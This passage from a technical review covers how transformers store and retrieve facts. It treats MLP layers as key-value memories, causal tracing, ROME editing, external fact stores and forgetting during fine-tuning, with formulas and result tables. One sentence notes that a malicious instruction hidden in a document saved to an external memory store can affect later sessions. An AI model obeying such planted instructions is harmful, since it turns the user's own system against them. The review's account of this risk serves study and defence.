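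The large drops on TriviaQA and PopQA mainly show how much the database contributed. Without it, the model did nearly as well as a standard model of the same size, which also answered few questions correctly. T-REx gives better evidence that facts had moved out of the weights, because the model without lookup did far worse there than the standard one. On biographies, it did better than the standard model even with lookup off.

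*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) tested the earlier, word-based kind of model by deleting facts from its database, including versions under other names, and then asking about them in 12,228 trials. With lookup disabled, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of trials. With lookup on, it still answered correctly in 0.7% of trials on the original database and up to 13.6% on one designed to make deletion hard. For example, after the fact that Washington is the US capital was deleted, the model could still get the answer from an entry naming Washington as the seat of government.

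The 0.11% figure is strong evidence that the model couldn't use these facts without the database. It is weaker evidence that the weights don't contain them, since a model trained to look facts up may fail to output facts stored in its weights when lookup is disabled. A retraining test like the one by Peng and colleagues would help to show whether the facts are missing from the weights or stored there but inaccessible.

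### Whether the rest of the network improves

Moving facts elsewhere might free the main network for other work. Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing two models with the same total size, training data and computation per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer is made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few run for any token. One model had 72 experts per layer to choose from. The other had 55 and used the freed weights for an Engram table.

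The model with the table scored higher on nearly every test, with the largest gains outside factual recall. On the factual tests, its score rose from 48.8 to 50.7 on TriviaQA and only from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA. Its score rose from 50.9 to 55.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 28.3 to 30.7 on a test of competition mathematics. After further training on long texts, accuracy at finding several requested items in them rose from 84.2 to 97.0.

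The researchers attribute this to the early layers having less work to do. In an ordinary model, the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents a country and represents the person only several layers later. Engram can retrieve information about the whole phrase at layer 2. The vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most like those at about layer 12 of the other model, which leaves more layers for other processing.

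This explanation concerns recognizing phrases more than storing facts about them, so the improvement doesn't show that facts had been crowding out reasoning. There was also a limit to how much of the network a table could replace. Smaller models performed best when the table took about 20 to 25% of the weights that are inactive for any given token, and worse when it took much more.

Pouransari and colleagues saw a smaller sign that storing facts elsewhere frees room in the main network. In their 410-million-parameter model, the main network trained alongside the memory bank averaged 55.5% on tests that need little specialized knowledge, against 53.2% for an ordinary model trained on as many tokens. They suggest that rare facts had moved into the bank and left room for common knowledge. But the main network had an extra general-purpose block of 50 million weights in this comparison. It also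 scored slightly higher on tests of specific knowledge, 41.8% against 41.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts had moved out of it. Co-LMLM scored about the same as a standard model on language understanding, so it showed no clear gain there from storing facts elsewhere.

### Adding new facts to a separate store

The prediction's main claim is that new facts do less damage in a separate store than in shared weights. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* by fine-tuning models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 made-up facts about people, such as birthplaces and occupations. Some models memorized the facts, and others learned to request them from a database. Training continued until each model could supply at least 95% of the answers.

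Memorizing facts lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a passage. Scores fell most for small models, but even the larger ones got worse beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that used the database kept their scores almost unchanged. They learned to use it in fewer than 20 training steps, however many facts there were.

Looking up a fact is itself a skill. Houliston and colleagues prove that an eight-layer transformer can look up facts about any number of people, using an induction head to copy the name from the question into its database request. Tiny models trained from scratch on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorized the answers even though they had a database, and failed when the researchers replaced it with a new one. With more facts, they learned a general way to form requests.

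Xu and colleagues point out that if a system automatically saves what it reads to an external store, a malicious instruction hidden in one document can affect later sessions.

Built-in tables allow a closer test of separation because the new material is stored in weights, but not in the shared ones. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) used three methods to teach a 48-layer model seven tasks in sequence. The first changed only rows in the model's phrase table, the second trained a single adapter throughout, and the third trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the main weights. Wu then measured how far the internal vectors for unrelated mathematics and code had moved, as a percentage of their original size.

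| What changed | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase table only | 26% | 15% |
| New adapter for each task, then merged | 64% | 35% |
| One adapter throughout | 97% | 39% |

With the table, the change in the mathematics vectors reached 25% after the first task and barely grew after that, while both kinds of adapter kept increasing it. The model with the table still solved every code problem that the original model could. So a separate store can protect the rest of the network even when its contents are learned by gradient descent.

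Learning later tasks damaged earlier ones as much in the table as in the single adapter, because the seven tasks used many of the same phrases and so changed the same rows. Ordinary text was mostly unaffected, since the model's output stays exactly the same if no task has changed the rows looked up for an input. The table was also worse than the adapter for learning difficult tasks.

Cai and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the changes more carefully. For each new fact, they find a change to the table's output that makes the model give the new answer across several wordings. They then calculate all the row changes together, minimizing:

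squared error in reaching the desired outputs + sum of *λ*ⱼ × (size of the change to row *j*)²

The penalty *λ*ⱼ is larger for short or common phrases, because the model looks up those rows when processing many unrelated texts. This calculation replaces long training, so new facts can be added quickly even though pretraining filled the table slowly.

After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of reworded ones. Fine-tuning only the rows for the original wording worked about as well on the original questions, but the model then gave the new answer to 59.1% of the reworded ones, because different words lead to different rows. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%, compared with 43.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general language tasks.

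More than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved rows that the edits had changed. The damage that remained came mostly from phrases that different facts shared, the kind of overlap that the hippocampus reduces through pattern separation.

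## How a transformer looks up a stored fact

The designers of an Engram table know where its contents are because they built it. In an ordinary transformer, gradient descent sets every weight, so researchers have to work out afterwards where a fact such as France's capital is stored. They have mostly looked in the MLP layers, whose calculation resembles a table lookup.

### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

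Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer) as a set of key-value pairs. Each key is a row of the layer's first table of weights and responds to some pattern in the text. The matching row of the second table is a value, which the layer adds to the running vector when the key responds. For a running vector *x*:

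output = *f*(*x*·*k*₁)*v*₁ + *f*(*x*·*k*₂)*v*₂ + … + *f*(*x*·*k*ₙ)*v*ₙ

The function *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike the shares in an attention head, these responses don't have to add up to 1, so any number of keys can respond strongly at once.

Suppose that running vectors had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan, and that the layer had a key identical to each. The values are Paris and Tokyo. These keys are orthogonal, meaning that their product is 0, so France retrieves only Paris and Japan only Tokyo. Now add Belgium at (0.8, 0.6), with a matching key and the value Brussels. Each country then retrieves the following mixture:

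| Input | Paris | Tokyo | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Japan (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Belgium (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The right answer still ranks first in each row, but the other answers are mixed in because the keys overlap. Changing the value for Belgium would also change what the layer returns for France.

A threshold can remove this interference. If the layer subtracts 0.8 from every match before applying *f*, the right answers fall to 0.2 and all the others to 0. This fails when two names have nearly identical vectors, but real vectors contain many more numbers, which leaves more room to keep names apart. Two random vectors of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1, typically have a dot product of only about 0.03 in size, so they are nearly perpendicular. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses this property to show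 how a single table of weights can hold the words likely to follow each word in a vocabulary. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues constructed MLPs that return chosen facts without retraining.

These constructions show what an MLP can store. To see what an MLP learns to store in training, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, a graduate student read the 25 passages that activated it most and found at least one pattern that recurred in three or more of them. Keys in the lower layers often responded to a particular last word, such as "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows. So the keys detect many things besides the subjects of facts.

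The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next token in its key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most values unexplained. A typical input also activated 10 to 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it, so a layer's output is usually a blend of values. With so many keys active at once, that model's MLP layers look more like the overlapping codes of the neocortex than the sparse codes of the hippocampus.

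### From a name to an answer

A layer that returns "Paris" for "France" can't answer questions about France by itself, because a question might be about the country's currency rather than its capital. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) get from a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" to "Apple". They found three stages in about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly.

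**The early layers add many facts about the subject** to the running vector at the last token of its name, whatever the question is. Researchers converted this vector into a ranking of tokens, and for "Iron Man" the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". By the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Canceling the early MLP layers' output in GPT-2 XL cut that share by about 88%, while canceling attention cut it by less than 30%.

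**The relation moves to the end of the prompt.** When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to relation words such as "is owned by", the probability of the right answer fell by 35 to 45%. The layers critical to this step came before the layers where information about the subject moved.

**Attention extracts the answer.** In the middle and upper layers, the last position attends to the subject. Blocking this attention lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position had the right answer as its top token. Before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads select it from among many other tokens.

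Some of those heads seem to hold facts themselves, as well as carrying what the MLP layers have looked up. In 30% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the value and output weights of some head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. The test is approximate because it applies those weights to the original token vectors rather than the enriched ones the head receives.

### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

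The idea that particular MLP layers store facts owes much to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which scrambles a prompt's subject and then restores the original activations. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" and measured how much restoring each activation brought back the answer "Seattle".

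Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of those middle layers could store any fact equally well.

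They tested this by writing new facts into a single layer with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the layer's second table of weights, *W*, as a memory in which *Wk* = *v*. Here the key *k* is the activity of all the layer's hidden units when the model reads the subject's name, not the row of weights belonging to one unit. ROME first searches for a value *v*′ that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the weights:

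new *W* = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The first bracket is the change needed in the subject's value. The rest of the formula controls which other keys the change affects. The matrix *C* describes how the layer's keys usually overlap. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.

In the example with three countries, suppose someone edits the model to change France's capital to Lyon. Without *C*, Belgium's value would shift by 0.8 times as much as France's, because their keys overlap by that amount. If France and Belgium are the only stored keys, *C*⁻¹*k* is (1, −1.33). Its product with Belgium's key is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so Belgium's value doesn't change. Adding Japan's key puts three keys in two dimensions, and Belgium's value then shifts by 59% as much as France's. The formula therefore reduces interference but can't eliminate it when a layer stores more keys than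 the keys have dimensions.

On 7,500 made-up facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one every time, and 96.4% of the time when the question was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did worse, scoring 87.9% on reworded questions and 40.4% on similar subjects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, which suggests that the edit affected more than one phrasing of the fact.

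However, each edit works in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output when prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark, which is a separate association. On average, edits generalized best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, which supported the tracing results.

### Looking up athletes' sports

Tracing identified layers, but it left open how those layers turn a name into a fact. Google DeepMind researchers tried to work this out for one kind of fact in Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They chose 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) the model knew, and removed as much of the network as they could without losing the answers. What remained had three parts:

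1. Attention in the first two layers, numbered 0 and 1, brings the tokens of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLP layers numbered 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which the sport is easy to read.
3. Attention heads, above all one in layer 16, read the sport from that vector.

Replacing the third part with a simple classifier built from the weights of the layer-16 head left accuracy at 98%. Accuracy was still 94% with the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onward removed, or 85% when the lookup stopped at layer 6. The model therefore looks up an athlete's sport when it reads the name, even if no earlier text mentions sport. This agrees well with the stages that Geva, Bastings and colleagues found earlier.

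The lookup uses about 50,000 hidden units, and the Google DeepMind researchers who studied it could not explain how they do it. One of the two ideas they tested was that individual units each recognize a whole name, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and supply every fact about the person at once. If so, the same units should matter for all of those facts. The researchers disabled units one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A unit's effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another, except for two facts that were both years. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers also reduced performance, so the layers weren't each doing the whole job separately.

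The other idea was that the early layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, which later layers look up. Scrambling would keep "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" apart although they share a token, much as pattern separation does in the hippocampus. The early layers did make names that share tokens somewhat less similar. But a probe's accuracy at reading the sport started at about 50%, where guessing gives 33%, and rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. If the early layers only scrambled names, the probe should have been unable to read the sport until the lookup began. The layers seem to separate names and look up facts at the same time.

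The researchers did find one unit that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. It was the most readable unit in the lookup, but it wasn't dedicated to baseball, since it also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links". Disabling it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, but the model could still recall many of them.

The failure to break the lookup into steps fits Google DeepMind's view that pure memorization has no meaningful intermediate steps. Each unit can be described exactly by a list such as "3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge", but a sum of thousands of these lists is no simpler than the original table. The study also had only 1,500 facts to explain 50,000 units that do many other things, so a broader set might reveal some order that this one couldn't.

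### Why tracing doesn't say where to edit

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is strongest. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts in GPT-J and found that, once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing effect barely helped predict how well the edit worked.

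Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within that range still changed them. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to overwrite, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing alone explained 1.6% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked.

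This could be partly because the edits were so easy. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and set other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. It explained the most on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

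The result on erasing facts matters most for removing dangerous knowledge. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, even though the place where a fact is stored seems like the natural place to start deleting it.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing shows where the activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. Since every layer adds to the same running vector, an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they suggest. This fits the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable as places to write a fact. It also means the original fact may survive a successful edit, overridden by a stronger signal.

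Tracing may still be useful, because the experiments compared layers, and tracing had also identified the last token of the subject, where editing does work better on average. Facts could still have specific locations too, since a fact could be in layer 18 even if a change at layer 6 is enough to override it.

Wang and Veitch give another reason not to infer location from a successful edit. In their work on truthfulness, they also edited one attention head at a time. For five of 24 randomly chosen heads, editing that head alone worked about as well as retraining the whole model, and none of the five stood out when they probed for truthfulness. At most one of the five could be the only place where the model stores that behavior, and probably none is.

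### Whether localization has improved

One reply to Hase and colleagues is that causal tracing was too crude, and that a better account of how the model recalls facts would show more reliably where to edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that choosing components by their role in recall makes edits and removals more robust. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual units instead of whole layers. It reports more successful edits and less damage to other facts than earlier methods that locate a fact before editing it, though the resulting text was somewhat less fluent. Methods based on causal tracing were particularly bad at leaving similar but unrelated facts intact. Finer localization therefore seems to make edits more precise, but a better edit is only indirect evidence that the selected units held the original fact.

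*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models to check whether the early findings apply to newer ones. In the GPT and LLaMA families, the early MLP layers again had large effects. In small models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence on Qwen was inconsistent at first, because holding those attention layers at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect. But then zeroing their output at the last token of the subject supported a larger role for attention.

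They conclude that these models store facts in early attention. The athlete study suggests another explanation. In the model it examined, attention in the first two layers combined the parts of a name before the MLP layers looked anything up. Restoring early attention in such a model would help recall, and removing it would hurt recall, even if attention stored no facts.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also suggests that Qwen is not an exception. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the main site was the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, with a smaller contribution from early attention. LLaMA and two models that fill in masked words had the same main site. The two studies used different sizes of Qwen model, so both results could be right.

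The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those that tracing picked out, so the researchers chose where to edit by trying the layers directly. In models that fill in masked words, edits at a good location worked for one-token answers but were much less reliable for longer ones. This was because ROME-style methods prepare an edit for a blank answer, while these models also have to complete answers that are partly filled in. Preparing the edit for those cases fixed much of the problem without changing where the edit was made.

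By 2026, the general region where a transformer stores simple facts seemed fairly well established, but the exact layer did not. *KnowledgeDebugger* concludes from its shifting results for the Eiffel Tower that causal tracing may be unsuitable for assigning a fact to a single layer. No newer method has clearly solved this, partly because nobody knows where an ordinary model actually stores a fact, so the results can't be checked.

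### What "facts are in the MLPs" can mean

"Facts are in the MLPs" is mostly right if it means that the MLPs contribute most when a model recalls a fact about a named subject. Resetting a small transformer's weights and retraining it also supports the view that the MLPs store facts. But someone who wants to delete a fact needs a stronger claim to hold, that each fact has its own small set of weights that the model uses for nothing else. The athlete study looked for something like this and found thousands of units working together, with different units mattering for different facts about the same person.

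Facts may also be stored outside the MLP layers. Some attention heads appear to link subjects to answers in their own weights, and attention can store facts in models that have no MLP layers. Deleting everything in the MLP layers that relates to a subject might therefore leave some facts about it in the model.

It also doesn't follow that skills are stored elsewhere. MLP layers make up about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, and many of their keys respond to wording, grammar or topic. Tracing studies have mostly used short statements with a subject, a relation and an answer. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that editing research has concentrated on such statements because they are the easiest to work with, which leaves open whether other kinds of learning follow the same pattern. Researchers would have to apply the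 same test to facts and skills in the same model to show that the two are separate.

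## What new learning does to old facts and skills

Peng and colleagues taught their 25-million-weight transformer both facts and a skill, then ran the same tests on each. They trained one group of the network's weights at a time on something new and measured what the network lost. The results bear on two of the predictions above: that facts and skills can share a network that learns them together, and that new learning damages old knowledge unless training mixes in old examples.

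### A memory and a skill in one network

The facts were 196,000 sequences of 64 random tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Each token after the first takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence contains 693 bits and the whole set contains about 136 million. At 3.6 bits per weight, the limit that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could hold about 90 million bits.

The skill was breadth-first search. Each problem gave a graph of 32 points, each linked to at most three others, with a start and a target. The network had to write out the search link by link, visiting the points nearest the start first. It trained on 256,000 graphs, and the researchers tested it on 10,000 new ones, counting an answer as correct only if every link was right.

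After training on both together, the network solved 93.25% of the new search problems and stored 3.60 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues found the same density in networks trained only on random sequences, so learning the skill didn't noticeably reduce the space available for facts. Storing the facts may have slightly hurt the skill, since copies of the network that later trained on search alone solved nearly every problem, though they also had more practice. Peng and colleagues didn't compare the shared network with two smaller separate ones, but the result is good evidence that mixed training lets facts and skills share weights, even when the network is full.

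### Which weights learn what

The researchers started from this network, froze all but one group of weights, and trained that group on either new random sequences or a new skill, depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up. Because the MLP layers are much larger than QK or VO, the researchers also trained a random subset of the MLP weights about as large as either of those groups.

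| Weights trained | New search solved | Old sequences kept after learning it | The same with 1% replay | New sequences stored (bits per trained weight) | Old search, token accuracy after storing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 91.2% | 54% | 80% | 1.54 | 22.8% |
| VO | 91.2% | 19% | 76% | 2.30 | Almost 0% |
| All MLP layers | 90.5% | 28% | 56% | 2.80 | 49.0% |
| MLP subset | About 86% | 39% | Not reported | 2.70 | 59.5% |

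The MLP weights stored the most new information per weight, and the subset of them did nearly as well as the full set, so their advantage doesn't come from size alone. QK and VO learned the new search fastest and best. Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation, neuropsychologists' term for cases where one kind of damage impairs one ability and another kind impairs a different one, as with amnesia and Parkinson's disease.

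Every group could do both jobs, though each was better at one, so the split is less clean than the term suggests. On the new search, the complete MLP layers came within 0.7 percentage points of attention, and the gap grew to about 5 points only when the two had equal numbers of weights. VO stored 82% as much per weight as the MLP layers.

The new skill, depth-first search, also closely resembled the old one, breadth-first search. Both use the same graph description and answer format, and the network already did breadth-first search mostly in attention. Attention may have learned depth-first search faster because it had a similar procedure to adapt. A skill unrelated to anything the network could already do would be a better test.

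### The cost to what the network already had

Weights that learn a new skill easily can still damage old facts. The QK and VO weights learned the new search equally well, but training QK left 54% of the stored information readable, while training VO left only 19%. VO training did even more damage than MLP training, although the MLP layers seem to be the main store of that information.

In the other direction, storing new sequences reduced the share of completely correct searches to zero, whichever group the researchers trained. One wrong step makes the whole answer wrong, so a network that gets each token right 60% of the time will get ten in a row right less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on single tokens as well, giving the network the correct steps up to that point. By this measure, storing facts in the MLP layers damaged the skill least, and storing them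 in VO eliminated it.

The theory predicts these losses when a network learns new material without practicing the old. A full memory doesn't explain them, because the pattern was much the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with a third as many old sequences.

Peng and colleagues found that mixing just 1% of the old sequences into training on the new search let the network keep far more of its memory and learn the search about as well. With VO training, the share it kept rose from 19% to 76%. Relearning the replayed sequences could account for only one or two percentage points of that gain, so nearly all of it came from sequences that were not replayed.

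Interleaving worked somewhat differently in McClelland and colleagues' penguin simulation, where practice on robins could protect the network's knowledge of sparrows because the two have similar codes and mostly the same right answers. Random sequences have no content in common, but they can share the machinery that reads them out, and practice on a few may be enough to keep that machinery working for the rest.

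### Separating storage from access

The earlier test, in which the researchers reset one group of weights and retrained the network on a tenth of the sequences, supports this explanation. With a light load, much of the remaining memory came back after a QK or VO reset, but none came back after an MLP reset.

Peng and colleagues conclude that VO mostly delivers what the MLP layers store. Training VO on a new search disrupts this delivery but leaves much of the stored information intact, so a little replay repairs most of the damage. Training the MLP layers overwrites the stored information itself, which replay of other sequences can't restore. This explanation fits the gains from replay, which were 57 points for VO and 28 for the MLP layers.

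The researchers also repeated the test with more sequences than the MLP layers could hold. A tiny part of the memory survived an MLP reset, 0.08% at one load and 0.26% at the heaviest, while recovery after QK or VO resets fell to about 1.8%. The researchers take the small rise after MLP resets as a sign that attention stores some of the overflow.

But at the heaviest load, far more than 0.26% should have been outside the MLP layers. At 3.6 bits per weight, those layers can hold about 57 million bits, and the full network about 90 million. More than a third of the memory must therefore have depended on other weights, yet almost none of it returned. Perhaps each sequence was spread across several groups, or perhaps the MLP layers also help retrieve what other weights store. Either could also help explain why nothing came back after an MLP reset at lighter loads.

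In a control experiment, resetting a random subset of MLP weights, as many as there are in QK or VO, left the skill of breadth-first search largely intact. The slower recovery after resetting QK or VO therefore wasn't due to the number of weights lost.

### Facts and skills in a pretrained model

The researchers then experimented on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They chose a weak model so that it would have plenty left to learn. They taught it three skills: predicting what a program will output, turning a conversation into a software command, and answering from a passage even when the passage contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. To test whether the model kept old facts, they used the trivia questions it had answered correctly before the training, about 2,400 out of 29,000. In a separate experiment, they taught it about 15,000 new trivia answers.

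| Weights trained | Program outputs predicted | Old answers kept after learning this | New trivia answers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 29.4% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| VO | 29.2% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| MLP layers | 21.1% | 6.8% | 92.2% |

The differences between training attention and training the MLP layers are much larger here than in the small network. Training attention also worked better for the other two skills. On software commands, for instance, training QK reached 55.6%, compared with 41.3% for the MLP layers. Training QK preserved the most old facts when the model learned each of the three skills. Storing new facts in the MLP layers preserved most of the model's skill performance, except at following passages, perhaps because the new answers competed with the ones in the text.

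VO training erased more facts than MLP training in the small network, but fewer in Qwen. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic skill training also uses some facts, so it acts as a kind of replay that keeps VO's access to facts working. With 1% replay, VO training also erased fewer facts than MLP training in the small network, but the researchers didn't test the explanation in Qwen.

Group size may be another reason. The researchers didn't match the groups for size this time, and the MLP layers make up most of the model, so training them changes far more weights. Some of the lost answers may also still have been in the model. A model trained to print program outputs might respond to a trivia question in the wrong way, which would count as forgetting. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of old training data brought back abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have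 destroyed.

Even so, in both models, training the QK weights teaches a skill with relatively little loss of old facts. In Qwen, it also teaches almost no new facts.

### How facts form during training

Language models also seem to learn how to retrieve facts before they store them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a transformer with 44 million weights as it learned made-up biographies, each with six details such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on each person's details in wordings it hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a passage.

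The network learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer was overall, such as how often each city appeared as a birthplace. Its performance then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people. It began to learn each person's birthplace only after this plateau.

During the plateau, the network gradually attended more to a person's name when predicting a detail about that person. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues saved one network's attention patterns at various stages of training and imposed them on a second network as it trained from scratch. The second network had no plateau when given patterns from after the first network's plateau. This is probably because training can link a birthplace to a name only if the error signal reaches the name. Until the network attends to the name when predicting the birthplace, the signal spreads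 over irrelevant words.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the network then learned more slowly about the people who appeared less often. It had learned more by the end of training when it started with a subset of the people and later included everyone. Once the network can look up details about a few people, it can apparently use the same mechanism for the rest.

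*Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge* (Jones and McClelland, 2025) also found that general patterns came before particulars. The paper describes a one-layer transformer trained on 92 sentences about the living things in Rumelhart's network. The transformer first learned which words usually follow "can" or "has", then separated plants from animals, trees from flowers and finally oaks from pines. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves. For a while, the transformer became more likely to predict that a pine has leaves, but further training corrected the error.

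Their explanation comes from a theory of simpler, linear networks. It breaks the training data into patterns, each with a strength *s* that depends on how much of the data it accounts for. If *a*₀ is how strongly the network expresses a pattern at the start, the time it takes to learn half of it is:

time to half-learned = (*τ* ÷ 2*s*) × ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

Here *τ* is a constant that gets smaller as the learning rate rises. If *a*₀ is 0.01, a pattern of strength 2 takes 1.3*τ* and one of strength 1 takes 2.3*τ*. The difference between plants and animals affects many sentences, so it is a strong pattern, while the pine's lack of leaves is part of a weak one. The transformer isn't linear, but its stronger patterns still emerged earlier and more steeply.

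In this tiny network, information about each plant or animal passed through the VO weights, which were enough for such simple facts. The MLP layer played no part. This is further evidence that a transformer can learn facts outside its MLP layers.

### How new facts erode old ones

Zucchet and colleagues next fine-tuned their network on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it learned very little about the new ones. The drop was larger when there were more new people. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such drop, so the problem was the new material, not simply further training on a small dataset.

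Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss and helped the network recover, but it didn't prevent the initial drop. Replay was less effective than in the experiment on graph search. Here the old and new material were both facts about people and probably competed for the same stored associations. The network had already begun to give confident wrong answers about people it hadn't been trained on, and training had to undo those answers before it could add the right ones.

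The researchers found that fine-tuning changed attention patterns very little, and they also reproduced the main results in a small MLP with no attention. They conclude that new facts mostly corrupt the associations in the MLP layers. This is compatible with the importance of access in Peng and colleagues' results, because attention patterns depend on QK and show only which tokens the model attends to. They don't show whether VO still passes on the right information from those tokens, and training damaged access most in VO.

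Forgetting also affects larger models. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, without replay. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained one copy of the model on the same statement repeatedly in two formats, and another on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the first copy answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, and the second answered 46%.

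The difference came almost entirely from how the model learned the later facts. In a further experiment, the researchers taught it one fact and then ten more, varying the training for each part separately:

| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages show how many questions about the first fact the model still answered correctly. Teaching the first fact in many different ways did not help the model retain it. The model retained it better when the later facts were taught with varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues note that training on one repeated sentence changes the weights more overall than training for the same number of steps on varied examples, which could explain part of the effect. That explanation would fit the theory's argument for small changes.

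Even with varied examples, the model's score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after it was trained on twenty facts. The researchers also tried forcing each new set of weight changes to overlap less with the earlier ones, which resembles pattern separation. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit. But the changes barely overlapped even without the constraint, so it had little to fix.

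The model retained traces of some forgotten facts. In 54 cases with repeated statements, it failed every question about an earlier fact, yet the log-probability it gave to the original statement typically kept 69% of the increase from training. About two-thirds of its wrong answers contained something from a later fact, as though the newer facts were interfering with the older ones.

O'Neill and colleagues call this indirect evidence for lost access. A statement about Zorvathine could remain more probable because the model still recognizes the name and the wording, even if it no longer stores the melting point. Retraining on a few of the facts and testing the others would be more informative, as it was with random sequences.

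### Whether facts that fit are easier to learn

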